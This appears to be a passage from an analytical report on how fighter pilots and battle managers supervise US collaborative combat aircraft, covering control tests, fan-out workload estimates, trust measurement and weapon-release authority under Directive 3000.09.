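Between October 2025 and October 2026, American companies and the Air Force announced five tests of this kind of control. In three of them, the controlled aircraft was an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics jet drone that stands in for a CCA.

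| Test | Operator | Aircraft under control | Orders reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | F-22 pilot in flight | One MQ-20 | A mission profile, with no details |
| February 2026 | F-22 pilot in flight | One MQ-20 | Manoeuvres, new waypoints, patrols and mock engagements |
| Announced February 2026 | One operator on the ground | One YFQ-42A | Various tasks over about four hours |
| Announced May 2026 | F-35 pilot on the ground | One MQ-20 in flight | Manoeuvres and new coordinates |
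| October 2026 | F-22 pilot in flight | One YFQ-44A | Manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks |

The first test took place over a Nevada range, and the companies paid for it themselves. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-22 Pilot Controls ‘CCA Surrogate’ Drone from Cockpit* dates it to 17 October, but Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* dates it to 21 October. General Atomics announced the test as one of its own demonstrations, and Lockheed Martin then said it had led the work. Lockheed Martin (2025) stressed that one pilot in a single-seat aircraft could direct a drone through a "simple and intuitive" interface. The companies released no pictures of the flight and few details of the mission, so outsiders cannot check how simple the pilot found the interface.

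The February flight at Edwards Air Force Base involved a wider set of orders. The pilot used Bashi, an interface made by the software company Autonodyne, to move waypoints, start patrols and assign mock engagements, according to AviationPros' *An MQ-20 Drone Just Teamed Up with an F-22 for Mock Combat* (2026). The president of General Atomics Aeronautical Systems said the drone's software also used its own sensors to make decisions. The pilot supervising it may therefore not have seen the sensor data behind a particular turn. General Atomics called the mission flawless but did not define an error or say how many orders the pilot sent.

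The YFQ-42A test is the four-hour flight mentioned earlier in connection with A-GRA. Oxford (2026), in *Sidekick autonomy software guides YFQ-42A test mission for CCA program*, reports that one person controlled the aircraft using Sidekick, mission software from Collins Aerospace. This is good evidence that the software can keep flying and accepting orders for the length of a real mission. But the description does not establish how often the operator sent orders, which could have been every minute or only ten times in four hours. Oxford also writes that the event paired the YFQ-42A with crewed fighters, which is hard to reconcile with a later report in The Aviationist that the first such flights took place in summer 2026.

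The F-35 in the May test stayed on the ground. Its pilot sat in the cockpit and used a tablet to send orders through a satellite in low Earth orbit, and the MQ-20 returned responses along with its location, height and velocity, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*. The test is evidence that the satellite route works, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a pilot can supervise a drone while flying an F-35.

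By summer 2026, crewed fighters had flown alongside both American CCA prototypes but had not controlled them. D'Urso (2026) reports in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* that Anduril said at the time that engineers had already tested fighter control in simulation and with real hardware. The October flight with the F-22 was the next step.

The Air Force's 16 October release did not give the date or place of the flight or name the supplier of the mission software, according to The Vanguard USA's *F-22 pilot directs Anduril's YFQ-44A CCA in flight test*. Without that name, nobody outside the programme can connect the aircraft's behaviour to a particular product. The Air Force plans to use the data to develop the software further, Stassis reported.

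Neither Stassis nor The Vanguard USA mentions a handover in flight. Somebody on the ground presumably supervised the Fury's take-off. That person may then have passed custody to the F-22 pilot, or may have kept custody throughout and let the pilot assign tasks, ready to overrule any of them. The announcement would be the same in either case, but the second arrangement is a much easier test because an operator with no fighter to fly is still watching the CCA.

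The accounts of all five tests leave out the details most useful for judging supervision: how many orders the operator gave, how often the aircraft did something else, how long the operator took to notice, and what other work the operator was doing. The tests show that an order sent from a cockpit can make a CCA manoeuvre, but how well a pilot would cope after the twentieth order, with enemy aircraft nearby, is still unknown.

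The Emerald Flag exercise could help answer that question. *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew about 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida to take part. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, director of operations at the Experimental Operations Unit, had said in September that CCA would join older and newer fighters in an attack on enemy air power for the first time. He expected their part to be small. When the article was written on 3 December, the aircraft had only just made the trip and there were no results yet.

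### What the cockpit should show

One response to Michael Atwood's complaint about flying a jet with a tablet is to replace the tablet. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots In US Air Force* reported that the February test had replaced it with software on the F-22 itself. This is doubtful, since the pilot used Bashi, which Singsit calls a tablet in reporting the later F-35 test. Building the same display into the instrument panel would free the pilot's hands, but the pilot would still have to read it.

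Another answer is to send the pilot less information. Major General Cain Baker, who runs the US Army's aviation centre, objects to putting several iPads and data feeds in a helicopter cockpit because they overload the pilot, according to Defense Daily's *U.S. Army Aviation Center of Excellence Wants Recon Drones With Multiple Sensors*. He compared future drones to the scout helicopter crews that used to fly ahead of him, who knew how to manoeuvre around a threat and did not call him every two seconds. He wants drones to share what they detect with each other and react to threats without consulting the pilot about every sighting.

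That would help an F-35 pilot too, but silence from a CCA is harder to interpret than silence from a trained crew. It may mean the search is going well, the link has failed, or the software has missed a problem. A quiet display should therefore still show the current task, the time of the last report and the planned track. It should interrupt the pilot only for events agreed in advance, such as a sensor failure or a task the aircraft cannot finish within its limits.

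Software that adapts to its pilot can also complicate a handover. Oxford writes that Collins designed Sidekick to adapt its behaviour to the pilot's working style. A pilot who flies with the same aircraft every week might welcome this, but a CCA that has adapted to the lead pilot may respond to the same order differently from what the second pilot expects. The second pilot would need to know about any such adjustment or be able to reset it.

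### The wrong turn

Major Greg Search, a test pilot who had earlier been an evaluator pilot on the MQ-9, was the first US Air Force pilot to operate a CCA, the YFQ-42A. His September 2026 essay in War on the Rocks describes the inappropriate turn mentioned earlier. He compares the moment he switched on the autonomy to changing jobs from pilot to dog handler.

Search points out that a human or an ordinary autopilot could easily have stayed inside the area. The test team still kept a specialist on call in case the software made an unforeseen decision. He stepped in because another unexpected turn could have led to a mid-air collision.

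The essay does not give the speed or the distance to the boundary, but an invented example shows how quickly an operator may have to act. Suppose a CCA is flying north at 450 knots, three nautical miles inside the eastern edge of its area, and turns right instead of left. In a 30-degree bank, it will cross the edge after about 47 seconds. Because the aircraft keeps moving east while it turns back, it has to begin reversing the turn within about 32 seconds to stay inside.

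During the search task, the operator had a planned heading ready and little to do but watch. One author writes that a fighter pilot racing to intercept an enemy may be able to give a CCA one order every five minutes. If the pilot checks on the CCA only when giving orders, the chance of a check falling within a particular 32-second period is 32 in 300, or about one in nine. The CCA could fly 37.5 miles in five minutes.

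A busy pilot therefore cannot be the main safeguard against a wrong turn. The boundary has to be enforced by software that the mission autonomy cannot overrule, like the safety systems that kept QinetiQ's Banshee inside its permitted area. The pilot can then watch for mistakes that no boundary would stop, such as searching the wrong stretch of coast.

### Search's proposed manual

A manoeuvre can surprise an operator because the software has failed or because it has found a better solution than the operator had. Search argues that existing manuals do not teach people to tell whether a surprising aircraft is "smart or broken". He proposes an "agent manual" that would cover every aircraft using an "agent", his word for mission software that works out its own way to complete a task.

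In one of his examples, a CCA is patrolling an area when one corner becomes unavailable. This makes little difference to a human pilot, but the software may cut the corner to cover more ground instead of flying along the new boundary. He writes that the Air Force would currently have to change a service-wide rule, amend the manual for that aircraft or leave the problem alone. A shared manual would give operators common terms for diagnosing the behaviour, and every fleet could receive the update at once.

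The Air Force already has mission-based manuals that cover more than one type of aircraft, such as those for flight testing and patient evacuation. Search proposes that the new manual base the risk assessment for a task on three factors.

The first is how hard the task is for the software. Humans think in missions, such as close air support or a strike on a distant target. He argues that the shape of the search area may affect the difficulty for software more than the type of mission does. An agent trained for close air support in rectangular areas might adapt more easily to a strike than to close air support in an irregular area. The manual should therefore divide missions into smaller tasks, such as avoiding a boundary or timing a weapon release. Operators should also compare the day's conditions with those in which the software trained.

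He also wants probability to replace intuition wherever possible. Simulators would produce a "heatmap" of how reliably the software performs each task. Before ordering a search of an irregularly shaped area, an operator could see that the software had often failed in similar areas and choose a rectangular one instead.

The last factor is how much attention the operator can spare. The manual should rate the same task as harder when the operator can send fewer corrections.

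Search rejects three other remedies. Senior leaders could tell units how to use the aircraft in combat, but he thinks the people who fly missions should decide what is useful. Existing manuals could include advice to expect the unexpected, but that is too vague to help anyone. The Pentagon could amend its directive on autonomous weapons, but that document is too general for rules about individual pieces of software.

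He is now a staff officer at Air Combat Command and has read its three draft volumes of CCA flying guidance, though he writes in a personal capacity. He does not quote or describe the drafts in the essay. He claims that no guidance yet teaches operators how to judge surprising behaviour, so he apparently thinks the drafts do not either.

The heatmap is a good idea, but it would require a lot of testing. If software completes a simulated task 300 times without an error, the tester can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 100 attempts under those conditions. To support a limit of one failure in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 attempts without an error. Computers can run that many, but the result applies only to that version of the software and to the conditions in the simulator. Search himself notes that a bug in the latest update can defeat any amount of training,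 and that sensors may deliver worse data in a real mission than in training.

Software updates can come quickly. Frank Kendall, the Air Force Secretary until January 2025, described a flight in an F-16 modified to use AI. The test team collected data from the flight, ran a million simulations and adjusted the software overnight for another flight the next day, according to C4ISRNET's *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (2026). This speed is very useful in an experiment, but in an operational squadron it could mean that what a pilot learned about the aircraft one day is wrong the next. Each update should therefore come with a short list of tasks whose results have changed.

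### The case for assuming a fault

Search acknowledges that crews have traditionally treated surprising behaviour as a malfunction, and that current procedures do so "for good reason". In software that follows written rules, a manoeuvre nobody programmed is a mistake by definition. The practice also has advantages that remain even when software can find its own solutions.

One reason for a standing instruction to intervene is that it saves time. The operator in the invented case has 32 seconds to stop the wrong turn and may need most of them just to understand what the aircraft is doing. Search turned the aircraft without waiting to find out whether its choice had some hidden merit.

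Other people also rely on the plan. The F-35 pilots and the crews of friendly air defences choose their own positions partly based on where they expect the CCA to be. A manoeuvre that seems excellent based on the CCA's sensor data can put it in the path of an aircraft its sensors have not detected.

But stopping every surprise also stops good manoeuvres. To take invented figures, suppose a CCA surprises its operator 12 times, ten times with a good solution and twice because of a fault. An operator who stops all 12 prevents two faults and loses ten good manoeuvres. The operator should still stop them all if each fault would do more than five times as much harm as each good manoeuvre does good. Because that balance varies, one rule cannot suit every situation. The operator should stop a surprising manoeuvre beside an F-35, where a fault could kill the pilot, but can reasonably let the aircraft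 continue over empty sea with fuel to spare, where a fault may only waste a few minutes.

Search's strongest point is that an air force which vetoes everything unexpected has paid for autonomy it will not use. He suggests that it should buy ordinary remote-controlled drones or missiles instead. His argument is persuasive for tasks in which the aircraft has to find its own solution, such as evading a fighter, but weaker for routine ones, such as joining a circling pattern. An air force can require completely predictable behaviour in routine tasks while allowing more freedom during a search.

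The limits in the original order offer a practical way to decide:

- If the manoeuvre breaks an absolute limit, the operator treats it as a fault, however clever it may be.
- If it stays inside the limits but could endanger people nearby, the operator stops it and asks questions later.
- If it stays inside the limits and threatens nobody, the operator checks the planned track and lets it continue while it still serves the task.
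- If the operator cannot tell, the CCA goes to an agreed circling pattern until somebody has time to look.

In Search's patrol example, a shortcut would therefore be a fault if it crossed the closed corner, but might be an improvement if it stayed inside the remaining area. The rule depends heavily on the pilot setting sensible limits, and it will miss faults that look ordinary. For example, if a CCA flew a perfect search pattern with its camera pointing out to sea, nobody would notice until they looked at the picture.

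### Building trust and measuring it

Kendall argues that operators must build up a basis for trust, mostly in simulators with a person in the cockpit, because simulators allow many more attempts than real flights. He said in July 2026 that pilots with CCA were beating pilots without them in these simulations and losing no crewed fighters. A young fighter pilot working on tactics had told him that the aircraft would save pilots' lives, C4ISRNET reported.

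Kendall gave no figures, and one side in such a contest may have had more aircraft. Even if CCA are as effective as he believes, a strong team can win while its pilots miss software errors that would matter against a better enemy. Kendall also championed the programme as Secretary, so his enthusiasm warrants some caution. He did warn that early setbacks in exercises could become an excuse to retreat from it.

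Bartlett expects live exercises to build trust too. Trevithick and Altman report that he told the same September audience the exercises would also show whether basic functions work properly, such as the button a pilot presses to designate a target. A pilot who has seen that button fail has good reason to distrust the system, even if they trust its autonomy.

A pilot should trust the CCA only on tasks it does well, so a questionnaire about how much pilots trust the aircraft cannot show whether they trust it too much or too little. In a controlled study, researchers would need to plant faults in a simulated mission and count how many the pilots caught and how many sound manoeuvres they stopped.

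Imagine two pilots who each supervise 40 simulated tasks, with a fault in ten of them.

| | Pilot A | Pilot B |
|---|---|---|
| Faults stopped, out of 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Sound manoeuvres stopped, out of 30 | 12 | 1 |
| Correct decisions, out of 40 | 27 | 34 |

Pilot B makes more correct decisions and would probably report more trust, but misses half the faults. Pilot A catches nearly all of them, but interrupts the aircraft so often that it may achieve little. An air force should prefer A when the CCA is flying close to the F-35s and B when it is searching alone over the sea.

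The study would also have to test pilots while they are busy. A pilot who only watches a CCA will probably catch more faults than one who is also flying an F-35 through a fight, so each pilot should do the test under both conditions. Faults should be rare in at least some sessions, because a pilot who knows that a quarter of the tasks contain a fault will watch far more suspiciously than one whose CCA has worked perfectly for a month.

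## How many aircraft one person can supervise

Public figures for how many CCA should accompany each crewed fighter range from three to eight. In September 2022, The War Zone's *New Details On The Secretive Air Force Plan For Teaming Fighter Pilots* reported that the US Air Force wanted one pilot to have limited control of as many as five. According to Trevithick, it was "not entirely clear" by December 2026 how many the service expected one person to manage at once. Search says in War on the Rocks that he can fly one drone if he is landing a jet with a joystick and potentially hundreds if he is managing patrols in fixed areas.

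At a military simulation conference on 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Cropsey said he doubted that pilots could cope with what the Air Force planned to send them. He warned that without care, the service could end up "drowning people in the data" once it had connected everything, Trevithick reported. He wanted a system like a phone, which is very complex inside but simple to use. He did not say how many aircraft one person could supervise.

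Some of the disagreement is about what to count. A ratio of CCA to fighters describes how many aircraft go on a mission, but the pilot may supervise only some of the CCA if a battle manager supervises the rest. The "hundreds" Search describes are aircraft that need almost nothing from him. Any such number means little unless it comes with a description of what the aircraft are doing, how long they can do it alone, and what else their operator has to do.

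### The fan-out estimate

Robotics researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of machines one person can direct effectively. The usual estimate needs two measurements. Neglect time is how long an aircraft can work acceptably without attention from its operator. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring one aircraft back to acceptable work. Then:

aircraft per operator = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

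Suppose a CCA can search for 300 seconds before it needs a new order, and the operator takes 20 seconds to check it and send one. During those 300 seconds, the operator can attend to 300 ÷ 20 = 15 other aircraft, then return to the first just as it needs a new order. The estimate is 16 aircraft per operator, including the first.

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, by Olsen and Goodrich, defines robot attention demand as the fraction of a person's time that one robot takes up. This measure gives the same result. Each CCA here takes 20 seconds out of every 320, or 6.25 per cent, so 16 of them take all of the person's time.

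The result depends heavily on what counts as acceptable work. A CCA circling over a quiet sea might need no attention for an hour, in which case the formula allows one operator to supervise 181 aircraft. Search's figure of "hundreds" is plausible for that kind of task, but it does not apply to combat.

Smarter software doesn't always raise the number of aircraft one person can supervise either. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot able to work alone for longer may also need more elaborate instructions. If new software doubled the neglect time to 600 seconds but each order took a minute to compose, the estimate would fall from 16 aircraft to 11.

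### The pilot's own flying

An operator with 16 aircraft would be busy every second of the mission. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Under that limit, the operator in the example can supervise at most 11 CCA.

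A fighter pilot has to supervise the CCA while also operating an F-35. The next table uses the same 300 and 20 seconds and the same 70 per cent limit, and changes only the share of the pilot's time that the F-35 takes. Those shares are invented.

| Share of time spent on the F-35 | Time left for CCA in every 320 seconds | CCA the person can supervise |
|---|---|---|
| None (a ground operator) | 224 seconds | 11 |
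| 30 per cent | 128 seconds | 6 |
| 50 per cent | 64 seconds | 3 |
| 65 per cent | 16 seconds | 0 |

The published ratios of three to eight aircraft per pilot roughly match the middle rows, so they are believable for a calm flight. But the same pilot can move from the second row to the last within a minute of meeting an enemy, with the same number of CCA in the air.

### Waiting and simultaneous demands

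The formula also assumes that the aircraft need help one after another, at even intervals. In combat, a single event can affect all of them. If an unexpected missile radar comes on and four CCA need new orders at the same time, the fourth waits 60 seconds while the pilot deals with the first three. At 450 knots it flies 7.5 nautical miles in that time, possibly towards the radar. The last of 16 would wait five minutes.

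Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the formula:

aircraft per operator = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each CCA waits an average of 40 seconds before the operator gets to it, the estimate drops from 16 to 6 (300 ÷ 60 + 1). An aircraft can wait because it is in a queue, as in the radar example, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs attention. The second cause turned out to matter more.

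Their experiment is old, but it is still one of the clearest measurements of the problem. Twelve people, most of them cadets or serving military personnel, each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. The drones followed preset routes, and the participants changed the plans as threats appeared. In three versions of the software, the participants also ordered each drone to arm and fire. In the fourth, the drones armed and fired on their own unless the participant vetoed it within 30 seconds.

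Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting time in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. Some participants forgot to order an attack and left a drone circling, while others let one fly into a danger area. When Cummings and Mitchell put the measured waiting times from the harder session into the formula, the estimated capacity fell by 36 to 67 per cent. It fell least for the most automated version.

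One of the other versions warned participants of busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. The participants focused so much on perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and in the harder session they were not effectively controlling even four. A designer trying to help an overloaded F-35 pilot could easily introduce a similar distraction.

Cuts of that size would reduce the estimate of 16 to about ten or about five. These figures are rough because only three people used each version of the software and the simulation ran several times faster than a real mission. The participants also had no aircraft of their own to fly, which probably made their task easier than a fighter pilot's.

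*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* finds that the largest team a person can manage always equals or exceeds the fan-out estimate, so not all research suggests that the simple formula is too generous. The study lets interaction and neglect times vary and lets the person choose which robot to help first. Its results probably differ because uneven demands leave the person idle at times, and they can use that time to help extra robots. The simulated robots were surveying an area, so making one wait reduced coverage, whereas a CCA that has to wait near an enemy missile battery may not survive.

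### What the pilot believes about the aircraft

Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) find a different fault in the formula. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, they argue that "neglect time" confuses how long a robot can work alone with how long its operator thinks it can. In their experiment, the two most common models both overestimated how many robots people could handle. Teams fell further below their potential the more the operator misjudged the robot's ability.

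Suppose a CCA can search alone for ten minutes. Under the simple formula, an operator who knows this could supervise 31 of them, while a nervous operator who checks each one every two minutes can supervise only seven. Overestimating how long a CCA can work alone is more dangerous. If it can manage only two minutes and the operator returns after ten, it spends eight minutes doing poor work that nobody corrects.

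The number of aircraft a pilot can supervise may therefore rise with practice, even if the software doesn't change. It may also fall after an update that improves the aircraft, until the pilot learns what the new version can do.

The 2025 dissertation *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* adds that older models cover only a person dealing with one robot at a time. This is a serious gap for CCA because a pilot short of time would want to give one order to several aircraft.

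### One order every five minutes

Search's pilot, flying at full speed to intercept an enemy, has time to give one order every five minutes. If the pilot commands four CCA in turn, each gets an order every twenty minutes. It must work acceptably alone between orders, and can fly 150 nautical miles in that time. With eight CCA, the interval is forty minutes.

The pilot can give an order only every five minutes, which is also how long an aircraft in the fan-out example could go without one (300 seconds). If a CCA can work alone for only that long, a ground operator with no other tasks might supervise 16 under the simple formula, but this pilot can supervise one.

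The pilot could give each order to whichever CCA needs it most instead of taking the aircraft in strict rotation. This would cut the wait for an aircraft in trouble to at most five minutes, provided that only one is in trouble. But the pilot would also have to spend attention working out which one that is.

A single order to the whole group would help more. The pilot could tell all four aircraft to screen the F-35s from the north and let them divide the work among themselves. The group would then get a new order every five minutes. But the pilot would give up detailed control of each aircraft, and one bad order would send all four to the wrong place.

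Experiments with ground commanders and large groups of robots support this approach but also show a risk of overload. *GURU (2026)*, a paper on automating complex engineering and operations, describes trials by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, sometimes without communications or satellite navigation. In later field studies, one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds, but the measured workload repeatedly exceeded the overload threshold.

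According to IEEE Spectrum, the commanders in the swarm research were most often overloaded when they had to devise several new tactics or check which vehicles were available to launch. The researcher Julie Adams concluded that the number of robots may matter less than people had thought. If she is right, an air force deciding how many aircraft to assign a pilot should first consider how many decisions they will require. Four CCA that share one simple task could be less work to supervise than two that need separate plans.

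### Simulator experiments with military pilots

Few published experiments put military pilots in charge of several uncrewed aircraft and measure how they cope. *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness* (Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte, 2025) describes one of the most recent. Five professional helicopter pilots sat in an attack helicopter simulator in Munich and assigned tasks to as many as seven drones, which could navigate, scout and attack by themselves. From time to time, a message told the pilot to look at a particular drone on the map, and an eye tracker measured how long the pilot took to do so.

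The median response time was 0.48 seconds with two drones and 0.80 seconds with three. Shillig and colleagues conclude that pilots' awareness of where their drones were seemed to fall once they had more than two, well short of the five to seven that the researchers had expected. But the evidence for a limit of two is weak. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the median fell to 0.54 seconds with four drones. Some slow responses with two drones probably came from a lack of practice, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

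A third of a second would rarely matter in itself, but the errors behind it could. When pilots lost track of a drone, their eyes sometimes went first to a different one, often the one they had dealt with most recently. A pilot who makes that mistake while sending an order might turn the wrong CCA. These pilots also had no flying to do during the test, so conditions were fairly easy.

In an older study, nine former military pilots each commanded three drones while also flying a simulated fighter. Each pilot faced four enemy aircraft and had ten minutes to protect an approaching bomber. The pilots' orders to the drones ranged from "turn left" to "attack target". Andrews, Rusnock and colleagues (2020), in *Reshaping Airpower*, used recordings of those sessions to build a computer model of the pilot's workload, then compared it with a version in which the pilot fought alone.

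The modelled workload averaged about 42 with the drones and 34 without them, on a scale where 60 marks saturation. In a typical run with drones, it passed 60 twice, both times when a radio call arrived. The highest peak without drones was 47. An air force that judged the arrangement by average workload would miss the moments when the pilot had no attention left.

The drones also improved the result of the battle. On average, 1.58 of the four enemies survived, compared with 3.78 when the pilot fought alone. Andrews and colleagues think the gain is probably worth the extra work. But this compared four friendly aircraft with one, so some improvement was likely even with mediocre supervision. The workload figures were also calculated from scores assigned to each task, not measured from the pilots.

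The radio problem is awkward for handovers, because the briefing that would relieve a busy pilot of a CCA is itself a radio conversation.

In a 2024 simulator study that more closely resembled the CCA programme, fighter pilots monitored four CCA for errors, reported odd behaviour and picked one to attack a ground target. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* reports that the presence of an unreliable aircraft did not significantly reduce experienced pilots' trust. The pilots may have sensibly blamed only that aircraft, or they may have been too forgiving. The finding does not show whether four aircraft were too many to monitor.

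The setup closest to a real cockpit has produced the least public data. Fletcher (2026) reports in *Navy F-35 pilots train to wield drones with touchscreen tablets* that US Navy pilots in F-35 simulators in Maryland used tablets to control several CCA at once, and that the team struck targets with guided missiles. She does not give the number of CCA per pilot, the pilots' workload or their errors. The Navy presumably has some of these figures, and publishing them would do more to settle the argument over how many aircraft one pilot can supervise than another successful demonstration would.

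### Two flights with two drones

In July 2025 the US Air Force announced that the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E had each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyries, jet drones made by Kratos, in air combat training over Florida. The Air Force Research Laboratory's account, *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms* (Hodges, 2025), describes the flight as a step towards "reducing pilot workload" but gives no measurement of workload. The F-15E has a second seat for a weapons officer, and Hodges does not mention whether that person helped control the drones. If so, two people shared the work in the F-15E, while the F-16C pilot did it alone.

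The US Navy ran its own test on 11 December 2025 at a range off California. Shield AI's software flew two BQM-177As, small jets normally used as targets for missile practice. Southern Maryland News Net reported that a virtual F/A-18 led the mission and directed the drones to defend patrol areas against two simulated enemy aircraft, and that they responded as tasked when the enemies approached. A Navy official said it was the first time her team had flown a fully autonomous aircraft on a mission beyond the sight of its remote-control operator.

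The Air Force flight is good evidence that a pilot in a real fighter can direct two drones. The Navy test shows that two real drones can carry out a shared task under a simulated leader, and that a squadron can practise this without paying to fly a fighter. But anyone directing them through a virtual F/A-18 would have felt no g-forces and faced no risk of collision.

Neither test shows that one person can safely supervise two drones in combat, let alone three or eight. As with the five control tests, the public accounts leave out the figures that the fan-out formula needs, such as how long each drone went without an order. Both tests also lacked a real enemy trying to jam the links or shoot down the fighter.

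A few flights without a serious error could not prove safety. After ten such flights, a tester could be 95 per cent confident only that serious errors would occur on fewer than about 26 per cent of flights.

A better test would repeat the same simulated mission with one CCA per pilot, then two, three, and so on. Olsen and Goodrich suggest finding the point at which another robot no longer improves the result. For CCA, the testers should also count the faults the pilot misses, since the battle score might keep rising after the pilot has stopped noticing them. They should base the limit on the busiest minutes of the mission.

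### When the pilot has too many

Suppose the lead F-35 pilot in the radar hunt is supervising four CCA when enemy fighters appear. The quickest remedy is to simplify the tasks by sending two of the CCA to circle in clear airspace and ordering the other two to stay in formation. Both tasks have long neglect times, so the pilot may be able to ignore all four aircraft for several minutes. However, the search for the radar stops, and the circling aircraft use fuel. The remedy works only if the pilot has prepared the orders in advance, because an overloaded person cannot compose four new tasks.

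Passing custody of two CCA to the battle manager keeps the search going, but the handovers first take up the pilot's attention. If each briefing and exchange takes the pilot 45 seconds, the two handovers take 90 seconds. By the earlier figures, the two aircraft would have needed only 40 seconds of attention in every 320, so the pilot would need 12 minutes to get that time back. In a five-minute fight, the handovers would therefore make the overload worse.

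If a pilot is going to pass custody of autonomous aircraft to a battle manager, the pilot should do so before the fight, for example when the radar plane first reports enemy fighters far away. The battle manager must also be able to supervise more aircraft. One who is already supervising ten will either refuse the handover or accept it and neglect something else.

The remaining choice is to bring fewer aircraft, which the planner has to decide before take-off. The planner should base the number on the pilot's busiest few minutes. If the pilot will have time for one order every five minutes during an intercept, and each CCA can fight acceptably alone for only ten minutes, the pilot can supervise two. A third or fourth should come only if it has a simple task to fall back on or another operator has agreed to take it.

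Bringing two CCA instead of four means fewer sensors and weapons and leaves the F-35s more exposed, so limiting the number out of caution can also lead to a pilot's death. A commander might reasonably accept poorer supervision of a CCA that carries only a jammer than of an armed one.

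## Who decides to release a weapon

One person can direct where an armed CCA flies while another decides what it may attack. In the radar hunt, the lead F-35 pilot has custody, but the air battle manager has weapon-release authority.

An attack also has several steps, and software can carry out some of them. The table gives one possible arrangement for the radar hunt.

| Step | What it involves | Who might do it |
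|---|---|---|
| Detect | A sensor picks up a vehicle near the coast | The CCA's software, or another aircraft sharing its data |
| Identify | Somebody decides that the vehicle is the radar and not a lorry | The ground specialist, with help from software |
| Select | Somebody picks that vehicle as the one to attack | The lead F-35 pilot |
| Approve | Somebody with the authority to do so permits the attack | The battle manager |
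| Release | The weapon leaves the aircraft | The lead pilot sends the order, and the CCA picks the moment |
| Abort | Somebody stops the attack | The lead pilot, the battle manager, or the software if the attack would break a limit |

One person could select, approve and release with a single press of a button, which is quick but removes a chance for somebody else to object. Splitting the steps among several people doesn't guarantee a better decision, though. If the specialist mistakes a lorry for the radar, the battle manager will probably approve the attack unless they have separate information about the lorry.

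The power to abort may end before the weapon arrives. A missile that averages 2,000 knots takes 54 seconds to fly 30 nautical miles. If it can't receive messages in flight, nobody can abort the attack during that time, even if the specialist notices a mistake two seconds after release.

### Custody without permission to fire

Custody lets the pilot send orders to the CCA, but some orders may still be forbidden. The battle manager can see friendly aircraft that the pilot's display may not show, and should also know whether the rules of engagement (a commander's orders on when forces may use weapons) allow an attack on that kind of target in that place. A commander might forbid attacks near a border for political reasons, even when the pilot has a clear radar picture.

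An attack needs both the battle manager's approval and the pilot's order, and control of the aircraft can change hands between the two. Suppose the battle manager approves an attack on a vehicle at 10:00, and the approval lasts five minutes. At 10:03 the lead pilot passes the collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) to the pilot of the second F-35. The approval is valid for two more minutes, so the second pilot can order an attack on a vehicle that he or she has never looked at.

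The safest rule is for the CCA to lock its weapons at every handover until the new operator has named the target aloud and the battle manager has confirmed the approval. A mobile radar may drive away during these checks. If the target is likely to move, the battle manager could name both pilots in the original approval, provided both have seen the picture.

### The missile firings

Public accounts of the American firings in 2026 give little information about who decided to release the weapons. Stassis reported that in July a YFQ-44A made a beyond-line-of-sight strike on a simulated target at Edwards Air Force Base. She calls it a live-fire test but does not say who approved the release, who sent the order or whether the software had proposed the target. The YFQ-42A's successful first missile launch, in November, showed that the weapon works with the aircraft, but not who decided to use it.

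Even a full account of a test firing would be of limited use for understanding who decides to release a weapon. Testers normally choose the target and clear the range well before the flight, so the person who approves the launch has little left to decide.

In Boeing's account of Australia's December 2025 firing, an operator aboard an E-7A radar plane took "custodianship" of the Ghost Bat, the crew of an F/A-18F found and tracked the target drone, and the E-7A's crew authorised the attack. The E-7A's crew therefore had both custody of the Ghost Bat and the authority to release its weapon.

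American developers have generally described a similar division between people and software. In *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen*, Moscioni (2025) writes that DARPA's plan for its air combat research let a person select and rank targets and choose the weapon, while the aircraft handled manoeuvres and the details of engagement tactics. Greg Search, writing in War on the Rocks, expects that software could one day control a CCA from engine start until its return, "except for target selection and weapon employment". Both are statements of intent and do not legally limit what an air force may build.

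### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on the subject is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It covers armed aircraft, whether a person flies them remotely or software does. It does not cover unarmed aircraft, such as a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) that carries only cameras.

The central rule of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Commanders also exercise judgment when they decide where to send a weapon, what it may attack and for how long, so the rule does not require a person to approve every shot.

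The directive requires the operator's display to make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system does, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The military services must certify that operators have the training to exercise the required judgment.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) notes in its annotated copy that the wording about human judgment did not change between 2012 and 2023. That wording has been central to the US position in international talks. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new version a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity.

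Some flexibility is sensible, because shooting down an incoming missile leaves less time for judgment than bombing a vehicle near a road. But the directive sets no minimum for what counts as "appropriate", so an outsider would struggle to show that a particular CCA doesn't comply.

The directive is more exact when it sorts weapons into categories:

- A **semi-autonomous** weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
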